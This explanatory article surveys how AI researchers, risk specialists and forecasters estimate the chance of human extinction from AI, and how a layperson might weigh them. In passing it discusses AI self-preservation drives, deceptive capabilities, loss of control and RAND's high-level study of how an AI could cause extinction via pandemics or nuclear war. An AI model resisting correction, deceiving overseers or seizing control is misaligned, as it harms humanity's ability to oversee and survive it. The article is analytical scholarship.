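# Whether AI researchers and other risk experts disagree about human extinction from AI, and whose judgement should count

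## The question, the groups of experts and the outcomes they are asked about

The extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause the deaths of all, or nearly all, human beings. Computer scientists who build AI, researchers who work on its safety, specialists in other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, and generalist forecasters have all estimated its probability, and their estimates differ a good deal. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical AI expert's estimate was about eight times the typical forecaster's. The dispute reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The release announced a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. AI scientists, heads of AI companies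 and people from other fields, including pandemic scientists, signed the statement, which did not give a probability.

The organisers of the 2022 tournament, in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, credit both the specialists and the forecasters with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future", but nobody can check those claims in time to use them. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, expects it to take many decades to learn which forecasts were more accurate. Even the outcome in 2100 may tell us little about this. Suppose one person gives extinction by then a 3% chance and another gives it 0.4%. If humanity survives, they will have given survival a 97% and a 99.6% chance, which is little reason to prefer either forecaster. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to compare them. For the long-range questions,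 the organisers therefore rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. This measures how well people understand other forecasters, which may not indicate how well they can predict the future.

### Who the experts are

A probability of extinction from AI depends on several separate judgements, and no profession covers them all. Hadshar identifies six in the written arguments of the tournament's teams: whether sufficiently advanced AI will exist by the date in question, whether it would have the means to kill on such a scale, whether it would have any incentive to, how suddenly it would emerge, whether it would be misaligned (pursue aims its makers did not intend), and whether people would hand it control of important systems.

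AI specialists are people whose work is to build AI, study its safety or study AI policy. AI researchers are the specialists who publish or do technical research on AI systems. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year in one of six leading conferences or journals. These researchers know the technology and have watched it progress. Grace and colleagues consider them among the people best placed to make an educated guess, but warn that they have no known skill at forecasting and may know little about the non-technical forces that shape AI.

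The answers support the warning. Overall, the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap of nearly 70 years, though the wording of the questions is one possible cause.

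AI safety researchers study how advanced systems might go wrong and how to prevent it, and AI policy specialists study the laws and institutions around them. Both groups tend to know the arguments for catastrophe in detail. Many other AI researchers appear not to. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with a list of terms. 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as keeping themselves running. Testing vocabulary may understate what people know, though, since 51% of the same sample agreed that drives towards self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI, which is a similar idea.

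Safety researchers, in turn, reported knowing somewhat less than their colleagues about technical machine-learning topics, especially hard ones such as Markov random fields, a family of statistical models. This is weak evidence about safety researchers in general, because they made up only 9% of Field's sample, about ten people at most, and most of them came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

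Outside risk specialists are experts in some other source of large-scale harm, such as pandemics, nuclear war, climate, disasters or humanitarian crises. Their knowledge is most relevant to how AI could kill people. Tournament teams who thought extinction plausible pointed to biological and nuclear weapons and to attacks on supply chains, while sceptics answered that millions of people live in very remote places and that reaching them would take a lot of resources. An epidemiologist or famine specialist has knowledge relevant to both points that a computer scientist usually lacks. Outside specialists cannot judge from their professional knowledge how capable AI will become, how fast, or whether its makers will be able to control it.

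Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. They are skilled at estimating probabilities from scattered evidence, and Hadshar suggests that they may be less prone to groupthink than specialists. However, their record comes mainly from short-range questions about geopolitics and economics. Forecasting extinction from AI involves a technical subject, a horizon of decades and an event unlike anything in the past, and there is little evidence that their skill carries over to any of these.

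The label "AI expert" covers different groups in different studies, and a headline about what AI experts believe can rest on any of them. Grace and colleagues required a recent publication in a leading venue. Field accepted people with graduate coursework in machine learning or a year of professional experience. The tournament had about thirty "domain experts" on AI.

### What the experts are asked to predict

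News reports often fail to distinguish between outcomes of very different severity. The smallest is an event that kills dozens of people, such as an attack planned with an AI system's help or the failure of a system that controls dangerous machinery. A person can think such an event is almost certain to happen one day and still think extinction is close to impossible.

The tournament defines an AI catastrophe as an AI-caused event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. With a world population of a little over eight billion, that means more than 800 million deaths, roughly ten million times the toll of the smaller event. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that nothing in recorded history may have killed so large a share of people so quickly. Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's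 people, but over decades.

Extinction means the death of all or nearly all humans, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The AI experts' typical probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was four times their probability of extinction, and the superforecasters' was between five and six times theirs. Quoting a catastrophe figure as the chance that AI will kill everyone therefore overstates that chance several times over.

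Permanent disempowerment means that humanity survives but loses control of its future for good, possibly without any deaths. Grace and colleagues put it in the same question as extinction, asking for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance and disempowerment without extinction a 9% chance should answer 10% to this question and 1% to the tournament's.

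"Existential catastrophe" is the usual umbrella term for extinction and any comparably permanent collapse or disempowerment, but its definition varies between authors. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than the tournament's extinction question, and his estimates run to 2120 rather than 2100. Hadshar warns against comparing the two sets of numbers directly. The informal term "P(doom)", meaning a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, is used even more loosely. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people who quote a P(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

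Answers also depend on whether the question assumes advanced AI. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants for the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can cheaply replace human labour of every kind) had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' typical answer rose from 0.225% to 1%. Their low figure therefore came partly from doubt that such AI would arrive in time, but 1% is still low, so a good part of it had other causes.

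### Median and mean

Members of a group give different answers, so a study has to summarize them as a single number. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted by size.

Suppose five people give the probabilities 1%, 2%, 5%, 7% and 10%. The median and the mean are both 5%. If the last person changes their answer from 10% to 90%, the median stays at 5% because the middle answer is the same, but the mean rises to 21%, which is higher than four of the five answers.

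When Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 researchers about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median is the better guide to what a typical member of the group thinks, and it is barely affected by a few extreme or careless replies. But it would also stay the same if the most worried respondents doubled their estimates. Someone who thought each respondent equally likely to have the right probability would have reason to adopt the mean. Comparing one group's median with another group's mean doesn't show whether the groups disagree, because the two measures can differ this much within a single group.

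### How a layperson can choose between experts

Someone outside all these groups still has to decide whom to believe. In *Experts* (2001), the standard modern treatment of this problem, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice with no reliable opinion of their own in a field can reasonably trust one expert over a rival. Goldman suggests judging the experts rather than the issue, and lists five kinds of evidence that can help: the arguments the rivals give, agreement among other experts, other experts' appraisals of the rivals, the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records. Later sections apply all five to the groups.

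Philosophers still dispute whether the approach works. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that laypeople have little hope of settling the issue for themselves, but doubts that they can do much better by judging the experts' reliability. Goldman was not especially hopeful either, and called the outcome "decidedly mixed". Part of the difficulty is that "expert" can mean different things. In Goldman's strong sense, experts have many true beliefs about their subject and can use them to answer new questions correctly. In a weaker sense, they need only know the evidence and what leading people in the field make of it. Nobody can yet demonstrate strong expertise on extinction from AI, because nobody knows which answers are true.

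*Arguments.* A novice can seldom check an expert's premises or tell how well they support the conclusion. But a novice following a debate can notice when one side answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman treats this as inconclusive evidence that the first side has greater expertise. Speed and polish are weaker evidence, since practised debaters have both.

*Agreement.* Numbers count for less than they seem to. A thousand disciples who repeat their guru's opinion add nothing to it, even if the guru is usually right. Goldman states the condition using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let H be the disputed claim, and suppose a listener already knows that expert X believes it. Learning that expert Y believes it as well multiplies the odds on H by this ratio:

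P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If expert Y would agree with expert X 80% of the time whether claim H was true or false, Y's agreement adds no evidence. If Y would agree 80% of the time when H was true but only 40% when it was false, Y's agreement doubles the odds that H is true. Y doesn't have to work in isolation from X, as long as Y has some chance of catching X's mistakes. Goldman rejects the suggestion that a novice should presume experts in a field are independent, because they often learn from the same few people. A small group whose members are reliable and think for themselves can outweigh a much larger one.

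*Appraisal by other experts* includes degrees, posts and professional reputation. Goldman regards these as another form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the examiners' own methods and basic beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, no one can tell that from the credentials.

*Interests and biases.* Financial interests can bias researchers' conclusions even when nobody lies. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is harder for an outsider to detect, because the colleagues who might confirm a finding have the same bias. Goldman gives the example of a research community that habitually exaggerates the strength of its evidence to attract funding.

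*Track record.* Goldman thinks this may be the novice's best evidence, because a question that only experts can answer today may be one that anybody can answer later. In 2000 an ordinary resident of Santa Fe, New Mexico, could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse there on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who gets many such predictions right has shown expertise that people who know no astronomy can recognise, and can then vouch for others or train them. Predictions of extinction from AI can't be checked in this way, so any track record the groups have must come from related questions, such as when AI would reach a given ability or how a war or an election would turn out. A good record on those questions is evidence about extinction only to the extent that both require the same skill.

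## What AI researchers say about catastrophic outcomes

In the early 2010s, some people expected human-level machine intelligence within a few decades, with serious risks to humanity, while others dismissed the idea as science fiction. To find out how expert opinion was distributed, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent a short questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 to four groups totalling about 550 people with varying claims to expertise. Their answers depended on the kind of work they did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, compared with around 7% among people in ordinary technical research.

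The survey can't show why the theorists gave higher estimates than the technical researchers. The theorists had presumably spent more time on the arguments for catastrophe, but people who already found those arguments convincing may also have been more likely to become theorists. An average across both groups depends on who is in the sample. With the same individual estimates, three theorists for every technical researcher would give an average of about 17%, while one theorist for every three technical researchers would give about 10%.

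### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, sent almost the same questions to everyone it could find who had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022 it contacted researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 of them (17%) took part. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, wrote to around 20,000 people and heard from 2,778, a response rate of 15%. That year, NeurIPS and ICML researchers gave answers very similar to those of the full sample, so the added venues do not explain differences between the years.

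In their surveys, Grace and colleagues asked about extinction in two ways. They told every respondent to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". From 2022, the researchers also asked each respondent one of several more direct questions, chosen at random. One was the general question, quoted earlier, about AI causing extinction or disempowerment. Another was about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI systems. A third, added in 2023, was the general question limited to the next 100 years.

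| Outcome in the question | Median, 2016 | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Answers, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 5% | 5% | 2,704 | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | not asked | 5% | 5% | 1,321 | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from loss of control over AI | not asked | 10% | 10% | 661 | 51% |
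| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 655 | 41% |

Each median is the probability that the middle respondent gave. Astral Codex Ten wrongly describes the 2016 median, a 5% chance of an extremely catastrophic outcome, as 5% of experts predicting one. The share of researchers who take the possibility seriously is much larger than 5%. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

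In both years, the median probability was higher for extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI than for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way. These answers are inconsistent, because the first outcome is included in the second and so cannot be more likely. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. But the inconsistency is smaller than it looks. People favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a few different answers can double the median. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least 10% on the general question, and 51% did on the question about control.

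The answer format mattered more. The mean was 16.2% on the general question but only 9% when respondents had to divide 100 points among five outcomes. If anything, the second figure should be higher than the first, because that question was conditional on very advanced AI existing. Some respondents may have counted disempowerment as merely "on balance bad", and having to split points five ways probably discourages extreme answers.

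The 100-year limit made less difference. It lowered the mean to 14.4%, which suggests that researchers who expect such an outcome mostly expect it within a century. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents the 14.4% as the researchers' estimate of extinction risk, although the question also covered disempowerment.

In 2022, AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome from it was 14%. In 2023 they moved the date forward to 2047, but the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell to 9%.

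The newest survey wave was run in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, gives a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18% for the probability of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, based on 1,489 answers. About a tenth of the people contacted replied.

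The median doubled, but the mean had already been 16.2% a year earlier. If the new figures are for the general wording, opinion need not have changed much. In 2023, 47% of respondents had already given at least 10%, so an increase of just over three percentage points in that share would have moved the median to 10%. The lower response rate could account for some of that increase. The answers are also two years old and predate all AI developments in 2025 and 2026.

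Other surveys have produced lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues of authors at NeurIPS and ICML, the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2022. Of 2,652 people contacted, 524 took part, and their median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked computational linguists whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of those who responded, 36% agreed, but only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population answered.

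### Objections to the questions and the sample

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich objects that many of the questions are written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. Some require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and Dietterich thinks almost any answers to these questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the questions don't specify how AI would cause extinction.

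Dietterich is right about the assumption in the five-outcome question, but the direct questions don't contain it. Their medians were the same or higher, so the assumption can't have produced the 5%. The broader complaint is harder to answer. All the questions mention extinction, and someone who has never considered it must still give a number. Dietterich doubts that most respondents did any careful analysis of the risk before answering.

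Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Much of the reply concerns a different criticism, that frightened researchers were more likely to take part. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to respond so that it would not hear only from enthusiasts. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey. Even if those who dropped out were the least worried people in the whole sample, the median answer would still be 5%, because that is also the answer at about the 47th percentile of the current results.

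Respondents with little interest in the subject provide better evidence. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% called it a particular interest, so AI safety researchers made up at most roughly a tenth of the sample. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. The people most worried about AI therefore cannot be the reason the median is so high.

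This deals with much of the concern about selection, but it also makes the number less convincing as an expert judgement. The low-interest group included people who said, in effect, that they couldn't remember thinking about the subject. If they give the same figure as everyone else, 5% may just be what researchers write down to acknowledge a possibility. However, people who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities, so reflection does not seem to lower the estimate, although people who are worried also have more reason to reflect.

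Selection can have a very large effect on survey results when organisers do not limit it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard University answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question before the event began. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The surveys also differed in wording, answer format and date, but the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, which probably explains much of the gap.

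People may also write 5% when they mean something far smaller. In a separate study, college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who meant 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. This is reasonable, though Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents might be susceptible to a weaker version of the effect.

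Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticises the survey's choice of venues, which leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspects that busy senior people ignore its invitations, as she did. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the answers, but they have no comparable evidence about ethics specialists.

AI Impacts concedes that its figures do not show how likely researchers think literal extinction is. Some respondents wrote in other outcomes they had in mind, and Grace sees some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the probability. The data therefore do not support the headline that AI researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

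### What researchers worry about without a prompt

A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries and asked them an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of them, behind malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%), the impact on jobs (7.1%) and several other concerns. Karanam concludes that human extinction is not what worries AI researchers.

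The count depends on how the team defined its categories. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate headings, although both are close to what AI Impacts asked about. Because one answer could fall under several headings, all three together come to at most 8.4%, which is still a small minority. The sample may also be less representative than AI Impacts' own, because only 4% of the people contacted replied. AI Impacts is the source of that figure and cites it in defence of its own survey.

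A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still name misinformation when asked what worries them most, if they are almost certain that AI will make it worse and already see that happening. The UCL question records only what comes to mind first, so people who don't mention extinction may still think the risk is significant. AI Impacts' 2023 respondents seem to have thought in much the same way. When they rated eleven possible problems, 86% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other problem.

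Still, the UCL result is a reason not to read too much into the 5%. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people equals 400 million expected deaths. Someone who firmly believed that, and ranked dangers by expected deaths, would probably name extinction first. Few people rank their worries this way, and AI Impacts' outcome includes disempowerment, which might involve no deaths. But many researchers seem to give a substantial probability when asked for one and otherwise think little about it. AI Impacts' own data support this reading, since 55% of those asked in 2023 said that people's concerns about future risks from AI are due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

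### The MIT study and its definition of catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), a study led by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, reported much higher figures. In it, 272 AI experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of risk using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 79% of the experts completed all of them.

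These were specialists in AI risk and governance rather than a cross-section of AI researchers. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from a database and through referrals, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other respondents came through professional networks or volunteered, and the researchers warn that such volunteers may be more worried than their peers. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one.

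Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21.0% for people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the panel still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

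This study's definition of "catastrophic" included harms far smaller than extinction, so comparing its numbers with AI Impacts' 5% doesn't show that risk specialists are several times more worried about extinction. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved any of the following: more than one million deaths, more than 100 billion US dollars in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. A million deaths is about one in every 8,000 people alive. The 2022 forecasting tournament set its threshold for a catastrophe roughly 800 times higher, and extinction would mean about 8,000 times as many deaths.

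The other two thresholds do not require any deaths. A wave of AI-enabled fraud could meet the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues first set it at 10 billion dollars, then raised it after pilot testing because some of the risks already cause more damage than that in a year. The panel gave false information a 12.8% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and its members were probably not thinking mainly of mass deaths.

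Saeri and colleagues note that the tournament's estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. They attribute the difference from their own results partly to their more lenient definition, and say the two sets of estimates are difficult to compare. Adding up the estimates for the 18 risks would not give an overall chance of disaster, because a single event, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, could count under several of them.

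News coverage has mixed the two kinds of estimate. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans, then presents the MIT panel's 10% as less alarming. NDTV reports the panel's thresholds for deaths and financial losses, but it turns a result about 18 separate risks into a single 10% chance that AI causes catastrophic harm.

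### How far researchers disagree with one another

Many more estimates became public in the autumn of 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned, warning that the leading companies were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed that the danger was real and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives figures from two other researchers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

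These figures cannot be averaged, because they cover different periods and depend on different assumptions. They also come from people who chose to speak. Irving's came from a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that found interviewees through its own contacts. Smartmania reports that the organisers call the sample unrepresentative, with too many safety-team members and people who had something they wanted to say.

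Opinions about how fast AI should advance are a different kind of evidence, because wanting AI to slow down does not commit anyone to a particular probability of extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% preferred slower progress over the next five years and 39% preferred faster. The gap could reflect a shift in opinion since then or differences in wording.

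Prominent individuals' estimates span almost the whole range of probabilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists figures from below 0.01%, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Differences in technical knowledge are probably not the main reason. LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks, yet the same list puts Hinton at 10–20% and Bengio at 20%, both at least 1,000 times LeCun's figure. Such lists exaggerate the disagreement, because people with extreme opinions attract more attention and because some estimates are for extinction and others for a wider range of disasters.

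Ordinary researchers are less extreme but still far apart. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of a December 2024 survey, apparently AI Impacts' latest. A quarter of the researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter put it at 25% or more, with some answers as high as 100%. About three-quarters gave at least 1%, and few of them can think the danger is imaginary, so Hanania goes too far when he concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". But the upper quartile was still 25 times the lower, while the typical AI expert and the typical superforecaster in the 2022 tournament differed only about eightfold.

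## How risk specialists outside AI rate the danger

In the 2022 tournament, experts on nuclear war, climate and biological threats estimated how likely AI is to kill everyone, and the next section gives their answers. In the large annual surveys of risk professionals, respondents instead rank AI against dangers such as war, inflation and extreme weather. The results show how much AI worries them, but not how likely they think extinction is. Two smaller bodies of work, studies by scholars of global catastrophe and forecasts by biosecurity experts, are more closely related to the likelihood of extinction.

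### Rankings by risk professionals

The best-known ranking is in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*. The Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting of political and business leaders, surveyed its own network in August and September 2025 and used 1,302 of the replies. Probably few of these respondents had studied human extinction. 38% worked in business, 24% in academia, 13% in civil society, and 10% each in government and international organisations.

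Each of them picked the one risk out of 33 that they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came eighth, with 4% of the choices. They then scored the severity of each risk from 1 to 7 over the next two years and over the next ten. AI's average score ranked it 30th over two years but fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk on the list.

The World Economic Forum suggests that AI may rank low over the two-year horizon because respondents think the harm is still some way off, or because they count it under other headings, such as armed conflict or misinformation. If they count it elsewhere, the ranking could understate how much they fear mass deaths involving AI. For example, someone who fears an AI-assisted pandemic could give a high score to the separate entry for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and a modest one to AI itself.

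The United Nations runs a similar survey and published its second set of results in September 2026. Its 1,300 respondents, from 155 countries, work in government, business, academia, civil society and international bodies. AI and other frontier technologies came 12th of 28 risks in importance, five places higher than in 2024, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *대규모 전쟁 위험, 2년 새 ‘급등’…임박도 16계단 올라 5위* (2026). In the first edition, the *UN Global Risk Report*, "importance" combined respondents' estimates of a risk's likelihood and severity.

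AI ranked highest in a survey that the French insurer AXA runs with the polling company Ipsos. In Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), experts put AI and big data first, ahead of climate change, up from fourth the year before. But 89% of the 4,345 experts came from AXA itself and the rest from its professional networks, according to L'ADN's *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années* (2026). AXA also changed both the panel and the list of risks in 2026, which could account for some of the rise. Insurance staff know a great deal about floods, fraud and liability claims, but their work doesn't involve pricing the risk of human extinction.

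| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Where AI came |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 1,302 people, mostly in business and academia | Likeliest global crisis in 2026 | 8th of 33 |
| World Economic Forum | 1,105 of the same people | Severity over two years | 30th of 33 |
| World Economic Forum | 1,105 of the same people | Severity over ten years | 5th of 33 |
| United Nations | 1,300 people in government, business, academia and other bodies | Importance | 12th of 28 |
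| Ipsos, for AXA | 4,345 experts, 89% of them from AXA | Impact over five to ten years | 1st of 20 |

These ranks don't measure how probable each risk is. For example, 4% of respondents picked AI as the most likely crisis of 2026, but they would have picked it whether they thought such a crisis almost certain or only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

The severity scores are an even weaker guide to likelihood. A respondent who gives extinction from AI a 0.1% chance and one who gives it 20% would presumably both score its severity as 7. Some respondents may have let likelihood influence their scores anyway, since the question asked about "likely impact". The scale also stops at 7, so it can't distinguish a disaster that kills a million people from one that kills everyone.

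A risk's rank also depends on what else is in the news. In the UN survey, pandemics and biological threats each fell eight places between 2024 and 2026, to 20th and 19th. There is no obvious reason why a new pandemic should have become so much less likely in two years, and the United Nations says that attention has shifted since Covid-19. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026) relays a similar warning that the environmental risks that fell in the ranking have become less visible, but not necessarily less dangerous. AI could have risen partly because it now gets more attention.

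The reasons people give for worrying about AI also have little to do with extinction. In the AXA survey, 34% of experts cited human rights, bias and the misuse of data, and 28% cited jobs, according to Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026). The third most common was that nobody can explain how an AI system reaches its decisions. The AI researchers in the UCL survey had similar concerns, mentioning misuse and misinformation far more often than existential risk.

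The World Economic Forum writes about AI mainly as a cause of unemployment, loss of purpose and military accidents. It calls loss of control to AI systems "the ultimate threat to societies", but mostly describes AI gradually taking over more of the work of running the economy and government, which is closer to disempowerment than to extinction.

People who respond to famines, earthquakes and epidemics would be especially useful to hear from, because they have seen how populations cope when normal life breaks down. These rankings do not report their opinions separately. In the Forum's breakdown, aid workers would fall under civil society or international organisations, together with campaigners and diplomats. No one surveyed for the three rankings was asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

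### Scholars of global catastrophe

A small group of researchers studies disasters that could kill a large share of humanity, whatever the cause. Some of them met in Oxford in July 2008 for a conference on global catastrophic risk. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal survey of participants' best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100.

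The median answers for superintelligent AI were 10% for at least a million deaths, 5% for at least a billion and 5% for extinction. For weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (machines that would build things atom by atom), the medians were 25%, 10% and 5%. The median for extinction from all causes together was 19%.

The participants seem to have thought that a superintelligent AI able and willing to kill a billion people would probably go on to kill the rest. Their median estimates for a billion deaths and for extinction were the same for AI, whereas for nanotechnology the estimate for a billion deaths was twice as high as the one for extinction. Rounding may hide a small difference between the two AI estimates, since people who think in steps of 5% can't easily express one.

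The 5% also matches the median that AI researchers later gave for an "extremely bad" outcome in 2016, 2022 and 2023. By Goldman's test, this is weak confirmation, because the participants had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophe and Bostrom was already a prominent writer on the dangers of superintelligence. The participants also took nanotechnology weapons, which still do not exist, as seriously as AI, so their answers may reflect what people in that field were discussing at the time.

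RAND, an American policy research organisation, took a different approach in 2025 by trying to work out in detail how AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist there, worked with an engineer and a mathematician. He writes in Scientific American that the team was sceptical about the danger from AI and doubted that numerical predictions of doom were of much use to policymakers. The researchers set aside their scepticism about the danger and examined whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would want to. They did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction.

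Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND examined three existing dangers that an AI might exploit: nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change. They concluded that killing everyone would be very hard, but not completely beyond an AI's reach. Nuclear war and climate change seemed unlikely to cause extinction, while pandemics seemed a bigger threat, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. Vermeer does not think AI research should be shut down, but does call for stronger safety measures and better planning.

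Extinction is much harder to cause than a catastrophe. A disaster that killed 99% of the world's people would leave more than 80 million alive, and one that killed 99.99% would leave more than 800,000. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, which would mean killing all but about one person in every 1.6 million. The last survivors would also be the hardest to reach, as the tournament's sceptics argued. Pandemics look more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, presumably in part because a disease travels with the people it infects, whereas bombs destroy particular places.

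Most AI researchers have no professional reason to think about this, and they may treat "AI becomes uncontrollable" and "everyone dies" as almost the same event when they estimate the probability of extinction. RAND's analysis is a good reason to distinguish the two. But a researcher could fully accept RAND's conclusion and still answer 5%, because the survey question also covered disempowerment.

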